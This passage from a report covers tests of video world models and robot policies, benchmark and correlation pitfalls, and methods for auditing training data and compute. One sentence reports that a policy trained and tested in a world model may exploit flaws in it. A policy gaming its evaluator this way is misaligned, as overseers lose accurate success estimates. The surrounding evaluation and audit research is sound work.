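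| | Falling ball (m/s²) | Wooden block on a slope (m/s²) | Pendulum period (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 9.81 | 2.58 | 1.06 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 0.45 | 2.06 | 2.36 |
| Cosmos3-Super-Image2Video | 0.076 | 0.13 | 17.95 |
| Wan 2.2 | 0.051 | 0.43 | 6.03 |
| Wan 2.7 | 0.16 | 0.061 | 1.83 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 1.84 | 0.23 | 3.13 |
| Genie 3 | −0.052 | 0.62 | 1.90 |

The ball from Cosmos3-Super-Image2Video accelerated at less than 1% of the real rate. Dropped from one metre, it would take about five seconds to land instead of just under half a second. When Wang and colleagues added a prompt listing things to avoid, the model produced the straightest line of any they tested, but the acceleration rose only to 0.088 m/s². The motion had almost the right mathematical form, but the acceleration was too low by a factor of more than 100. Voters had nevertheless preferred this model's videos to those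 of every other open-weight model.

No single playback speed explains Cosmos3-Nano's errors. A model might generate slow-motion video, which is common on the internet, and playing a video k times too slowly divides every acceleration by k² and multiplies every period by k. To match Cosmos3-Nano's results, k would have to be 4.7 for the ball, 2.2 for the pendulum and 1.1 for the block. The results table gives one value per setting with no margin of error, so small differences between models may be due to chance, but no model came close to the real acceleration of the ball.

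Collisions were harder still. Six of the ten combinations of model and prompt produced no valid video of a Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which one swinging ball knocks another out at the far end. In the best video, the outgoing ball had 76% of the incoming ball's momentum, compared with close to 100% in a real cradle.

Physics simulators have the laws of motion written into them, but they also make large errors when objects collide or bend. Wang and colleagues rebuilt 14 of their experiments in three simulators, Isaac Sim, Genesis and Newton, using the measured properties of each object and otherwise default settings. They divided each simulator's error by the typical difference between one real trial and the average of all real trials. A value of 1 therefore means the simulation was about as close to the average as a typical real trial.

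| Experiment | Isaac Sim | Genesis | Newton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic tetrahedron falling onto a slope | 1.26 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
| Bouncing ball | 15.63 | 22.50 | 22.71 |
| Stretching satin | 0.73 | 1.51 | 0.73 |
| Satin sagging under its own weight | 7.94 | 11.73 | 19.90 |
| Flinging satin | 128.26 | 8.54 | 9.25 |
| Shearing foam | 26.13 | 15.26 | 26.57 |

Isaac Sim's ratio of 128 is so high partly because the real cloth repeated its motion so exactly. Multiplying each ratio by the real variation gives the error in curvature, the measure used for cloth. Isaac Sim's error was about seven times larger for the sagging satin than for the flung satin. Wang and colleagues deliberately did no tuning, so careful tuning might reduce these errors. Even so, a robot that practises throwing or folding cloth in an untuned simulator may learn movements that fail on real fabric.

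Physics-IQ covers more kinds of event, including fluids and magnetism, but gives less detail about what went wrong. *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles* (Motamed, 2026) describes the test's 396 eight-second videos of 66 scenarios. A model receives the first three seconds, or only a single frame, and generates the next five. The test compares where, when and how much things move in the generated and real videos, and combines the results into a score from 0 to 100. A score of 100 means the generated video matches a real one as closely as two real recordings of the same event match each other. NVIDIA reports 59.7 for Cosmos3-Super with three seconds of video and 43.8 with a single frame. The scores rise to 63.4 and 48.9 when the model generates several videos and another program picks the best.

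Such rankings can also depend on details of the benchmark. *Physics-IQ Verified* reports an audit that refined 57.6% of the samples and changed the scoring. The rankings of six models before and after the audit had a Kendall's τ of 0.46, so about four of the 15 pairs changed order.

### Responding to actions

If a world model lets a user move through a scene, testers can check how it responds to commands by measuring the camera's path. *Olaf-World* (2026) describes one procedure:

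1. Choose a fixed series of movement commands for which a true video exists.
2. Give the model the first frame and the commands, and let it generate its own video.
3. Use software to reconstruct the camera's path from each video.
4. Align the two paths and measure how far apart they are, frame by frame.

The alignment removes differences in scale, because the software cannot reliably distinguish a large room from a small one. A model that always moved the camera half as far as commanded would therefore score no worse for the error.

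*WorldMark* (2026) applied action tests to ten interactive models. Yume 1.5 came first for picture quality and last for moving in the commanded direction. *WanderBench* (2026) found a similar trade-off among eight models that let a viewer explore an existing video. The model with the best camera control had the worst picture quality. A picture is easier to keep sharp when the camera barely moves, so a ranking by appearance can favour models that do not follow commands. The eight models also preserved the people and objects in a scene much better than the timing of events.

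Failed actions are the most important test of whether a world model follows a robot's commands. If a gripper closes a centimetre to the left of a cup, the model should show the cup staying on the table. *DreamTrue* (2026) tested this with 240 sequences of actions, some of which had failed in a physics simulator. A standard world model often showed the robot completing the task after a failed grasp, and its success rates were wrong by an average of 12.9 percentage points. Further training on what happens when the actions change reduced the error to 7.1 points.

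### One set of weights, scores from 8% to 84%

Developers also test world models by planning with them, as Assran and colleagues did when they used V-JEPA 2 to choose a robot arm's actions. LeWorldModel's two published test procedures gave very different scores, so Singh ran the developers' weights under several other procedures, with 50 attempts each, to find out why.

| Goal | Maximum steps | Goals reached |
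|---|---|---|
| Where the recorded agent was 25 frames later (repository) | 50 | 84% |
| Where the recorded agent was 100 frames later | 50 | 12% |
| Where the recorded agent was 100 frames later (paper) | 150 | 14% |
| The target that the recorded agent had been trying to reach | 150 | 8% |

The weights and the planning method were the same throughout. Tripling the number of steps raised the score for goals 100 frames ahead by only one success in 50, so almost the whole drop came from the choice of goal. The 84% and 8% tests used the same 50 starting positions, but the goal was on average 46 units away in the first and about 136 in the second, in an arena roughly 192 units across.

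The paper's protocol also selects unusual recordings. The 10,000 recordings in the dataset are at most 101 frames long, so only those that ran to the limit have a frame 100 steps after the start. In 98.5% of these, the recorded agent ran out of time before reaching its own target. The appendix may refer to a goal up to 100 frames away, which would make every recording eligible, but Singh did not test that reading. Singh wrote to the developers but had received no reply by publication.

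A published planning score therefore means little without the distance to the goal, the number of steps allowed, and the score that random actions get on the same task. Random actions reached 18% of the nearby goals, a higher share than the trained model reached under any of the harder protocols.

Singh also found that accurate prediction does not guarantee good planning. The reimplementation produced two more models, one less accurate than the developers' and one more accurate. From least to most accurate, the three models' errors in predicting the next step were 83%, 41% and 12% of the error from assuming that nothing moves. For nearby goals, success rose with accuracy, from 78% to 84% and 94%. For distant goals with 150 steps, the least accurate model reached 80%, while the other two tended to overshoot and reached only 14% and 26%. Choosing the model with the lowest prediction error would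 therefore have meant rejecting the best one for distant goals. Accuracy may not be the cause of the difference, because the least accurate model also received one past frame instead of three. Each model also comes from a single training run.

### Predicting how a policy will do

The most direct test for robotics is to run the same policies in the world model and on real robots. In one of the larger studies, *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind adapted its video generator Veo 2 to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would see after a series of movements. The policy received an instruction and real images of the starting scene, then chose its movements. Veo generated the resulting images, the policy responded to those, and so on for eight seconds of video. People then watched the video and judged whether the robot had succeeded.

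The team did this for eight policies on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and repeated the tests on real robots. Veo ranked the policies accurately, but the success rates it predicted were too low. The team also changed the scenes by adding toys, covering the table with coloured cloth or substituting unfamiliar objects. For the best policy, the correlation between predicted and real success across these changes was 0.86. That figure is uncertain because it is based on very few conditions, but Veo correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would be the hardest change.

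It also found dangerous behaviour. In one generated video, the robot closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The team rebuilt the scene with props, and the real robot did the same. Looking for dangerous behaviour this way doesn't require accurate success rates, because a person can check each suspicious case on a real robot.

Google DeepMind says Veo has trouble with contact, especially with small objects. In one example, an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another. The company also says eight seconds is too short for many household tasks.

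Later studies report higher correlations. *RoboWorld* (2026) describes a model that reproduced the real RoboArena ranking of eight policies using 100 hours of GPU time, with GPT-4o as the judge. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) tested six RoboArena policies in a model called HF-WM. *ProWorld* (2026) compared three world models across 12 combinations of policy and task. *BWM* (2026) reports results on the benchmark *WorldArena* (2026), which uses a physics simulator instead of real robots.

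| World model | Policies | Compared with | Correlation | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboWorld | 8 | Real robots | 0.989 | *RoboWorld* |
| HF-WM | 6 | Real robots | 0.983 | *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* |
| ProWorld | 12 policy–task pairs | Real robots | 0.95 | *ProWorld* |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 12 policy–task pairs | Real robots | 0.67 | *ProWorld* |
| Ctrl-World | 12 policy–task pairs | Real robots | 0.33 | *ProWorld* |
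| Ctrl-World | 5 | Physics simulator | 0.986 | *BWM* |

Ctrl-World has a correlation of 0.33 in one test and 0.986 in another. The higher figure comes from WorldArena, which deliberately uses five policies of different ability, making them easier to tell apart. It also compares the world model with a simulator, which may be easier to match than reality. The correlation depends on the whole test, including the choice of policies, so a buyer can't treat it as a fixed property of the world model.

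### How a correlation of 0.98 can mislead

*AnyRank* (2026) also used Ctrl-World to predict the results of RoboArena policies. The predictions correlated strongly with the actual results when a policy called PG-Bin was included, but Ctrl-World predicted the order of the other policies poorly.

One very weak policy can make the correlation high even when a world model ranks the other policies wrongly. Suppose five policies succeed in 5%, 50%, 52%, 54% and 56% of real attempts, and the model predicts 5%, 56%, 54%, 52% and 50%. The model reverses the order of the four better policies, but the ordinary (Pearson) correlation is still 0.98. The correlation between the ranks is 0.

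Readers should therefore look for a rank correlation as well. RoboWorld's is 0.970 over eight policies, so at most about one pair of neighbours was out of order. This makes its result much stronger than the Pearson figure alone would. Google DeepMind uses another measure, the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, it takes the largest real gap in success between that policy and any other that the model ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these gaps. In the example above the result is only 0.04, because the policies that the model misorders are only a few points apart in real success.

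The HF-WM result has a different weakness. The model received the actions that each policy had already taken on the real robot, so the policy never had to respond to generated images. *OSCAR* (2026) describes the same shortcut with seven policies. This shortcut tests whether the model shows the right consequences of known actions, but it cannot replace the real test because somebody has to run the policy on a real robot first. The actions may also reveal the outcome, since a robot that has dropped something often reaches for it again.

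World models tend to overestimate how often weak policies succeed because their training data consists mostly of successful attempts. *GroundedDream* (2026) reports that Ctrl-World overestimated success most for the weakest versions of a policy, which made the versions look more alike than they were. In *ProWorld*, a policy that always failed on the real robot would succeed about 18% of the time in the model, based on a line fitted to the results. Adding recordings of failures to the training data reduced this to about 11%.

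The AI judge can make mistakes too. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reports a test of its judge on 48 recordings of real robots whose outcomes people had already labelled. Without such a check, an outsider cannot tell whether a wrong success rate comes from the video or from the judge.

A world model whose results match the real world for known policies may not match it for new ones. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a new policy might reach situations the model has never seen, or exploit a flaw in the model. The risk of exploiting a flaw is greatest for a policy that was trained as well as tested in the world model.

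### What outside users can test in Genie and Cosmos

When Google DeepMind launched Genie 3 in August 2025, it listed several limits. Users could interact with a world for only a few minutes, characters could perform a limited range of actions, and the model struggled to simulate several independent characters together and couldn't reproduce real places with perfect accuracy. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced Genie 3's successor in October 2026 and advertised "advanced physics". *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Google acknowledges objects and visual details can still drift over time.

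*Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced the model's release to eligible Google AI Ultra subscribers in November. A subscriber could test the physics by asking for a ball dropped from the top of a two-metre door and recording the screen. The fall should take 0.64 seconds, or about 19 frames at 30 frames a second. To test memory, the subscriber could note what is in a room, leave, and come back to see whether anything has changed. Repeating each test 20 times would give a failure rate. Testing whether Genie 4 can evaluate robot policies would require a way to send it a robot's movements and return the images to the policy.

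Cosmos 3 is easier to examine because anyone can download the weights, feed in robot actions and repeat a test on the same version. NVIDIA's warnings are mostly about the measurements. It says that automated scores tend not to reflect failures of timing and physics, and that even the best AI judges miss some faults. It also couldn't reproduce the PAIBench-G benchmark's published image-to-video results, and used a different judge for its own comparison.

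NVIDIA had Claude Opus 4.6 rewrite the text prompts into the format used in Cosmos 3's training, and outsiders should do the same before comparing video-quality scores. Plain sentences may produce worse videos from the same weights, and a fair report would give results for both kinds of prompt.

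## How could an auditor verify the data and computing behind a claim?

An auditor can find contradictions by comparing a company's published figures, but to confirm that a dataset exists and that a model learned from it, the auditor has to examine the recordings and the training records. Few developers release either, and released model weights are a poor substitute.

### What released weights reveal

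Xiaomi released Xiaomi-Robotics-1 in August 2026. According to TechNode, the release covers post-training on real robots, deployment and benchmark evaluation. Anyone with suitable hardware can therefore check scores such as the 57.4% that Xiaomi reports on RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks. The 100,000 hours of gripper recordings remain private.

An auditor can't tell from the size of the weights how many hours of recordings a model was trained on. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 5 billion parameters takes up about 10 gigabytes whether it was trained on 1,000 hours or 100,000. Performance is also a poor guide, because a developer can raise it with a larger model, better-chosen recordings or more practice on the task.

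### Auditing a dataset by sampling

Suppose a company claims 270,000 hours of recordings, as Generalist did for GEN-0, and agrees to an audit. If the recordings average five minutes, there are 3.24 million files.

The company first commits to a fixed list of recordings. It computes a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single bit. It lists each hash with the recording's length, date and device, then gives the auditor a hash of the whole list. After that, the company cannot add, remove or replace a recording without changing the list's hash. At 32 bytes each, the file hashes take up only about 100 megabytes.

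The auditor chooses what to inspect only after the developer has sealed its records. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) propose this order for audits of language-model training. They choose the sample using random numbers that a public source issues after the records are sealed, so neither side can predict it. For a claim about hours of recordings, the auditor should draw random moments rather than random files, so that a ten-minute recording is ten times as likely to be picked as a one-minute one.

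For each clip, the auditor checks the hash and the length, then compares the video with the device's records. The records shouldn't place a device in two cities at once, and its motion sensor should register a jolt when the picture jolts. Upload logs, equipment invoices and wage records also help, especially when another company holds them. These checks could also expose double counting of left and right grippers, since nearly every clip would have a matching clip with the same operator and time.

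As with robot attempts, if an auditor finds no defects in 300 clips, the defect rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, or at most about 2,700 hours of this dataset. If 6 of the 300 clips were defective, the 95% interval would be about 0.7% to 4.3%, or roughly 2,000 to 11,600 hours. The size of the dataset barely affects these percentages, so 300 clips would give about as precise an estimate for Dyna's million hours.

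Finally, people judge whether the recordings are useful. Two reviewers could check whether each sampled moment shows somebody handling an object, with a third settling disagreements. If they judged 60% of the moments useful, the margin of error would be about 5.5 percentage points, so the recordings would contain between 147,000 and 177,000 useful hours. Mixing in clips from a public dataset would help readers see whether the reviewers were unusually strict.

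### Why near-duplicates need their own test

A random sample can miss the fact that half the dataset consists of copies. Suppose the company has only 135,000 hours and adds a slightly cropped copy of every recording, with a false date. Cropping changes the hash, so no two hashes match, and each sampled clip looks genuine on its own. The auditor would notice only if the sample included both versions of a recording, which has about a 1.4% chance of happening. Even if the company had only 2,700 hours and stored 100 versions of everything, there would be roughly a one-in-four chance that no two of the 300 sampled clips came from the same recording.

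The auditor therefore has to compare each sampled clip with the whole collection. NVIDIA's method for removing duplicates from the Cosmos data would be suitable. Checking 300 sampled clips against all 3.24 million takes about a billion comparisons, while checking every clip against every other would take over 5 trillion. If half the dataset were copies, the auditor should find a match for nearly every sampled clip.

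Two genuine recordings of someone folding towels also look alike, so the auditor has to decide how similar recordings must be to count as copies. One way to set that threshold is to plant altered copies of some recordings and measure how many the search finds. Without that measurement, a search that finds no matches might simply have missed them.

All of this would establish that the recordings exist, but the company might still have trained its model on a small part of them.

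### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, designed a way for a developer to show that it carried out a training run. One purpose was to settle disputes over stolen models, since a thief might have the finished weights but not the record of how they came about. During training, the developer saves:

- the model's weights at regular intervals, known as checkpoints
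- which items of data the model received at each step
- cryptographic signatures of the data
- the settings, such as the learning rate.

The verifier loads a checkpoint Wₜ, repeats the next k training steps with the recorded data, and compares the result W′ₜ₊ₖ with the developer's next checkpoint. The interval passes if

d(Wₜ₊ₖ, W′ₜ₊ₖ) < δ

where d measures the distance between the two sets of weights and δ is a tolerance. Some tolerance is necessary because GPUs don't always round and add numbers in the same way, so even an honest run rarely repeats exactly.

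Repeating every interval would take as much computing as the original training. Jia and colleagues suggest that the verifier check only the intervals in which the weights changed most, because they expect a forger would need some large changes to reach the stolen model.

*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed how to exploit this rule. A forger who knows that the verifier checks the largest changes can carry out a few large, genuine updates and invent the rest. A forger can also exploit the tolerance by drawing a line from some starting weights to the stolen ones and placing checkpoints along it so close together that each step is smaller than δ. An earlier version of this attack worked against a verifier that accepted a 10% difference after 100 steps, but checking shorter intervals could defeat it. Fang and colleagues found attacks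 that needed less computing and worked under a range of settings. They conclude that nobody can prove such a scheme secure without a better theory of how neural networks learn.

These attacks are designed for a thief who wants to avoid the cost of training. A company that exaggerates its data, by contrast, did train the model and has genuine records of doing so, so it only has to misstate the data it used.

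### Proof-of-training-data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, address false claims about the data directly. The developer gives the verifier the dataset, the code, the settings and the checkpoints. The method then has four parts:

1. **Fix the order of the data.** Before training, the developer hashes every item and combines the hashes into a random seed. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one item produces a completely different order, so the developer cannot swap in another dataset afterwards.
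2. **Test what the model has just memorised.** A model usually predicts an item unusually well just after training on it, and this advantage then fades. For an item x and weights W, the verifier calculates M(x, W) = (average error on held-out data) − (error on x). M should jump at the first checkpoint after the model is supposed to have seen x.
3. **Look for odd changes in the weights.** An unusually large change between two checkpoints may mean that the developer left something out of the record.
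4. **Retrain suspicious segments**, as in proof-of-learning.

Choi and colleagues tried four kinds of deception on GPT-2, a small language model.

| Deception | What the developer does | How the verifier detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Gluing | Joins the start of one training run to the end of another | Large change in the weights; no memory of the earlier data |
| Interpolation | Invents checkpoints between two sets of weights | No jump in memorisation |
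| Addition | Trains on data it does not declare | Large change in the weights, then retraining |
| Subtraction | Claims data that it did not train on | Weak memorisation, then retraining |

Data subtraction, in which a developer claims data it left out of training, is the form of cheating that matters for a headline number of hours. To test for it, the verifier measures how much the model's memorisation of each item jumps over a segment of training, and finds the level that only 10% of held-out items fall below. About 10% of any claimed items the model never saw should also fall below this level, but items it did see rarely should. If 3% of all the claimed items fall below it, then at most about 30% of them were missing from training. In the GPT-2 experiments, this test distinguished honest segments from ones with as little as 5% of the data missing, though the verifier would still need to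 retrain a suspicious segment to confirm the deception.

The new tests used 1% of the data and added about 1.3% to the computing needed for the original training, not counting any retraining. For the earlier example of a 2-billion-parameter model and a million hours of 480p video, 1.3% is about 900 GPU-hours. The verifier would also need the whole dataset and hardware similar enough to repeat parts of the run.

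The method misses small amounts of undeclared data confined to a few segments, and slight edits to the weights. It doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the data doesn't exist until the model starts acting. Choi and colleagues also warn that the memorisation tests may need changes for models trained repeatedly on a small dataset, as robot policies often are in post-training. Video may also cause false matches because one minute in a kitchen looks much like the next, so a model might appear to have memorised a clip that wasn't in its training data if the preceding clip was.

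The method also doesn't establish that the data is any good. A company could train on 135,000 hours of recordings and a cropped copy of each recording, declare 270,000 hours, and pass. To rule this out, the verifier of the training and the auditor of the recordings need to work from the same list of hashes.

### Exact replay

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed the need for a tolerance. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers affects the last digits of the total. The team wrote software that fixes this order on NVIDIA and Apple GPUs and on ordinary processors. An auditor can then repeat a training step on a different kind of chip and should get exactly the same bits.

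They used it to train a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, and released the data, the code, a tool for replaying steps and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Training was about five times slower than with optimised ordinary software on the same 48 GPUs. At the speeds they report, replaying one step would take about 15 minutes on a single H100, or many times longer if the auditor has to work forward from the last checkpoint. Replaying the whole run would take a single auditor a lot of computing, so they want many people to check a few steps each.

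Random checks are better at finding widespread cheating than rare cheating. Xia and colleagues calculate that an auditor who checks 10 of 200 steps has a 5% chance of catching at least one false step if there is only one, 23% if there are five and 41% if there are ten. They tried to improve these odds by focusing on steps where the developer's own log shows an unusual change in error or weights. In one setting, this found altered learning rates with 67% less audit time than random checks. But skipped updates rarely looked unusual, and looking for five of them took 38% longer than with random checks. A company that exaggerated its training by skipping steps would therefore be harder to catch this way.

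### Can a test show that a particular video was used?

A membership test is meant to show, from a model's behaviour, whether the model was trained on a given recording. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, tried this on two robot policies, OpenVLA and π0-FAST. They trained each policy on half of a set of simulated demonstrations and held out the other half. They then compared the policy's action at each moment with the recorded one, expecting smaller errors on the demonstrations it had trained on.

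The table shows the share of training moments that the test identified, averaged over four datasets. The error rate depends on how many unseen moments the tester is willing to misidentify as training data.

| Unseen moments wrongly identified | OpenVLA | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 58% | 29% |
| 1% | 70% | 73% |
| 5% | 80% | 92% |

Averaging the errors over a whole demonstration worked much better. At the strictest setting, the test identified every training demonstration for OpenVLA and 96% to 99% for π0-FAST. Peng and colleagues label this setting as having a 0.1% false positive rate, but they used only 100 unseen demonstrations per dataset, so even with no false positives, the true rate could be as high as 3%.

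These conditions favour the test because each policy was trained on about 200 demonstrations, repeated many times, while a model pretrained on a million hours might process each hour only once. Peng and colleagues studied only fine-tuned policies because of the cost of larger experiments, and they note that similar tests on language models are difficult for this reason. The basic test also requires the recorded movements, which most human video lacks.

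A positive result can mislead even when the error rates look low. Suppose one household in 1,000 is in a company's training data, and a test identifies 70% of those households while wrongly identifying 1% of the others. Only about 7% of the households with a positive result would be in the data.

An auditor can't use membership tests to count the hours of training data either, because each test requires a copy of the recording. But the auditor could test a sample by taking 300 clips from the company's list, recording 300 new ones in similar places, and checking whether the model predicts the listed clips better. A clear difference would be evidence that the company had used the list for training, though not that it had used all of it.

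### Records of computing

The software that assigns work on a computing cluster logs which chips ran, for how long and on what job. A cloud provider's bill is harder for the developer to alter because another company issues it, but it covers all rented time, including time when the chips did little. Donaghy and colleagues used about 32,000 GPU-hours at roughly half of full power, but reached only about 5% of the chips' peak speed. Applying the usual assumption of 40% of peak speed to their bill would have overestimated the computing eightfold.

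An auditor can use computing logs and bills to refute a claim more easily than to confirm one. Suppose a developer claims to have trained a 2-billion-parameter model on a million hours of 480p video. By the earlier estimate, one pass through that video takes about 71,000 GPU-hours, so the claim would be false if the records showed a total of only 5,000. A total of 200,000 wouldn't confirm it, because most of that time might have gone to experiments or failed runs.

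Preparing data also leaves records. Xiaomi used another AI model to caption its 100,000 hours of video in roughly two weeks, or about 300 hours of video per hour. An auditor could compare the logs of that work and the captions with the list of recordings.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips also save occasional snapshots of the weights while training a model. An inspector could later ask the developer for the data, settings and checkpoints that led to a snapshot, and check whether they are consistent with it. Some chips also have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that can sign a statement about the program it ran. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTUNE, which uses such hardware when checking samples of a fine-tuning run. The auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the signature still wouldn't establish that the video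 was genuine.

### Trade secrets and people's homes

Developers have good reason to refuse these audits, since the data, weights and settings are often their most valuable property. Choi and colleagues suggest giving the verifier only hashes at first, and running the tests on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The developer would load the full data there, and the verifier would leave with only the results.

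Another approach is the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to a dataset and a set of weights, then proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. An auditor can then ask for a calculation on the hidden data, perhaps a count of hours or near-duplicates.

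Such proofs take a lot of computing. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) gives an example with a small network for recognising handwritten digits, in which the computation took 1.5 seconds and the proof took 16.7. It also notes that the method doesn't hide the training procedure, which may be secret too. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a kind of proof that needs less computing, and the amount doesn't grow with the number of training steps. It certifies only that the model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by the auditor, so it couldn't verify how many hours of data the model was trained on.

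A zero-knowledge proof can't replace the person who judges whether a clip is useful, but letting someone watch the clip may invade the privacy of the people in it. Xiaomi, for example, recorded its own robot data in real homes. Such recordings may show children, medicines or documents, and the people filmed may have agreed to AI training but not to inspection by strangers.

An auditor could watch the clips on the company's premises, without keeping copies, while software blurs faces and screens. Blurring a file changes its hash, so the software would have to check the original's hash first and blur only the displayed picture. An intermediary could also ask some of the people on the list whether they recorded a clip on the stated day, without giving the auditor their names.

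People should be able to refuse to have their clips audited, but the auditor must not replace those clips with others, because the company could then use refusals to hide bad recordings. If 15 of 300 clips were unavailable and the rest were clean, the auditor could count all 15 as defective. The upper limit on the defect rate would then be about 8% instead of 1%.

### Has anyone carried out such an audit?

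As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent audit of the training data or computing behind a robot policy or world model. The experiments by Choi, Donaghy, Xia and their colleagues all used language models. Peng and colleagues tested robot policies, but they had trained those policies themselves and already knew which demonstrations they had used. Singh rebuilt LeWorldModel, and Ma and colleagues repeated the last stage of training for LingBot-VLA 2.0. They were testing whether a recipe worked and did not examine the developers' training records.

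It would be easiest to start with public robot datasets. A developer that trained a policy on DROID could save the checkpoints and the order of the training data for an outside group that already has the recordings. The group could then try proof-of-training-data on a robot model without seeing anyone's private video.

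## What do laws, lawsuits and company filings reveal?

Developers rarely volunteer their training records, but laws and courts can sometimes make them disclose some of them. The EU and California now require certain AI developers to describe their training data. Leaks and lawsuits have also produced evidence about where training video came from, and factories that use robots can confirm or contradict the makers' claims.

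### Which models the EU rules cover

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a summary of the content used to train it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must also keep a private file on the model's design, data, computing and energy use, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. The AI Office could therefore check public claims about computing that nobody else can check. Developers who release their model's weights under a free and open-source licence may be exempt from keeping the file, but must still publish the summary.

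These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has enforced them with fines since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by August 2025. NVIDIA released its first Cosmos models in January 2025 and said it had trained them on 9,000 trillion tokens. It doesn't yet have to publish a summary for them.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission first proposed 10²² FLOP and raised the threshold tenfold in July 2025, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The Commission says 10²³ FLOP is typical for a model with one billion parameters trained on a large dataset. By the usual formula, such a model would process about 17 trillion tokens.

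The table applies the test to four NVIDIA models, using the compute estimates given earlier.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Output | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos3-Super | about 5.7 × 10²⁴ | Text, images, video, sound, actions | Meets both parts |
| First Cosmos, 7 billion parameters | about 1.4 × 10²⁴ | Video | Meets both parts |
| Cosmos3-Nano-Policy-DROID | about 3 × 10²⁴, nearly all inherited from Cosmos3-Nano | Robot movements | Fails on output |
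| GR00T N1.5 | about 5.8 × 10²³ | Robot movements | Fails on output |

A robot policy can therefore use several times the threshold without its developer having to publish a summary. But the test is only indicative. The Commission may treat a model as general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks, even if it falls below the threshold, and may exempt one that passes the test but can do too narrow a range of tasks. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

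World-action models are harder to classify. One that generates video from an instruction could pass the test, while a version that outputs only movements, like Fast-WAM, could fail it even if trained on the same recordings. Resolution also matters because, by the earlier estimates, a 2-billion-parameter model trained on a million hours of video would fall well below the threshold at 256p but exceed it at 720p. Two companies could therefore claim the same number of hours, but only one might have to publish a summary.

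Many robot developers start from another developer's model. The Commission regards them as providers of a new model only if their own training used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. According to Epoch AI's figures, NVIDIA's robot training for GR00T N1.5 used about a fifth as much compute as had gone into the earlier models it built on. Even a developer that exceeds the one-third threshold has to document only its changes and the new data.

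Above a higher threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and loses the open-source exemption. Cosmos3-Super's main pretraining alone used more than half that amount. Whether the model exceeds the threshold could depend on how regulators count the compute from its other training stages and from the existing Qwen model that NVIDIA built on.

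### What a training summary contains

NVIDIA's documentation for *Cosmos 3* links to a training content summary, so at least one world-model developer has produced one. The company's summaries for Nemotron, its family of language and multimodal models, show how much information the EU requests in its form.

The form asks for the amount of video only in broad bands. In August 2026, NVIDIA ticked "10,000 to 1 million hours" for the Nemotron 3 family. A developer with EgoScale's 20,854 hours of video would tick the same box as one with 900,000. The top band is "more than 1 million hours", which would cover both Dyna's million hours and NVIDIA's 20 million. A summary could expose a company that claimed a million hours but had 5,000, but not one that claimed four million but had two million.

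An earlier summary, for a Nemotron model released in October 2025, appears to misstate one of these bands. Its middle band for video runs from 10,000 to 1 billion hours, but NVIDIA probably meant 1 million, as in the later summary. Taken literally, the ticked box would allow up to 50 times the raw video collected for Cosmos.

An appendix to the October 2025 model's summary has 14 entries for public video datasets, but they come from only five sources. ActivityNet, a collection of videos of human activity, appears six times. NVIDIA does not give the hours of video for any entry, so readers cannot tell which supplied most of the video.

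The summaries are more useful on where data came from. The form has a field for the most relevant web domains that the developer crawled. NVIDIA left it blank in the earlier summary, although it said that crawlers had collected videos. In the August 2026 summary, it listed github.com and youtube.com. NVIDIA says it respects robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers should avoid on a website. It has not signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which includes commitments on copyright.

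NVIDIA is more specific in the model card for *Cosmos 3*, the information page that accompanies the weights. The technical report names no sources for the main video collection, but the card lists 340 million samples of "YouTube Video", which appear to make up about 98% of the 348 million video samples used to train the generator. NVIDIA does not say in the card how it obtained the videos. It lists them under "Public Datasets" and describes its public data as "commercially permissive", which many YouTube creators would dispute.

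The card also gives a total of 1.3 billion data points, combining text, images, video clips, soundtracks and action sequences. Most or all of the 139 million audio samples are probably the soundtracks of clips already in the video count, since the number matches the technical report's count of clips with usable sound. Axios' *Nvidia expands AI push with Cosmos 3 world model* (2026) reported a different figure from NVIDIA's launch: 400 million real and synthetic videos, about 50 million more than the card lists. Synthetic videos may account for the difference, but the card lists only images and captions as synthetic data.

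### California's AB 2013 and the transparency index

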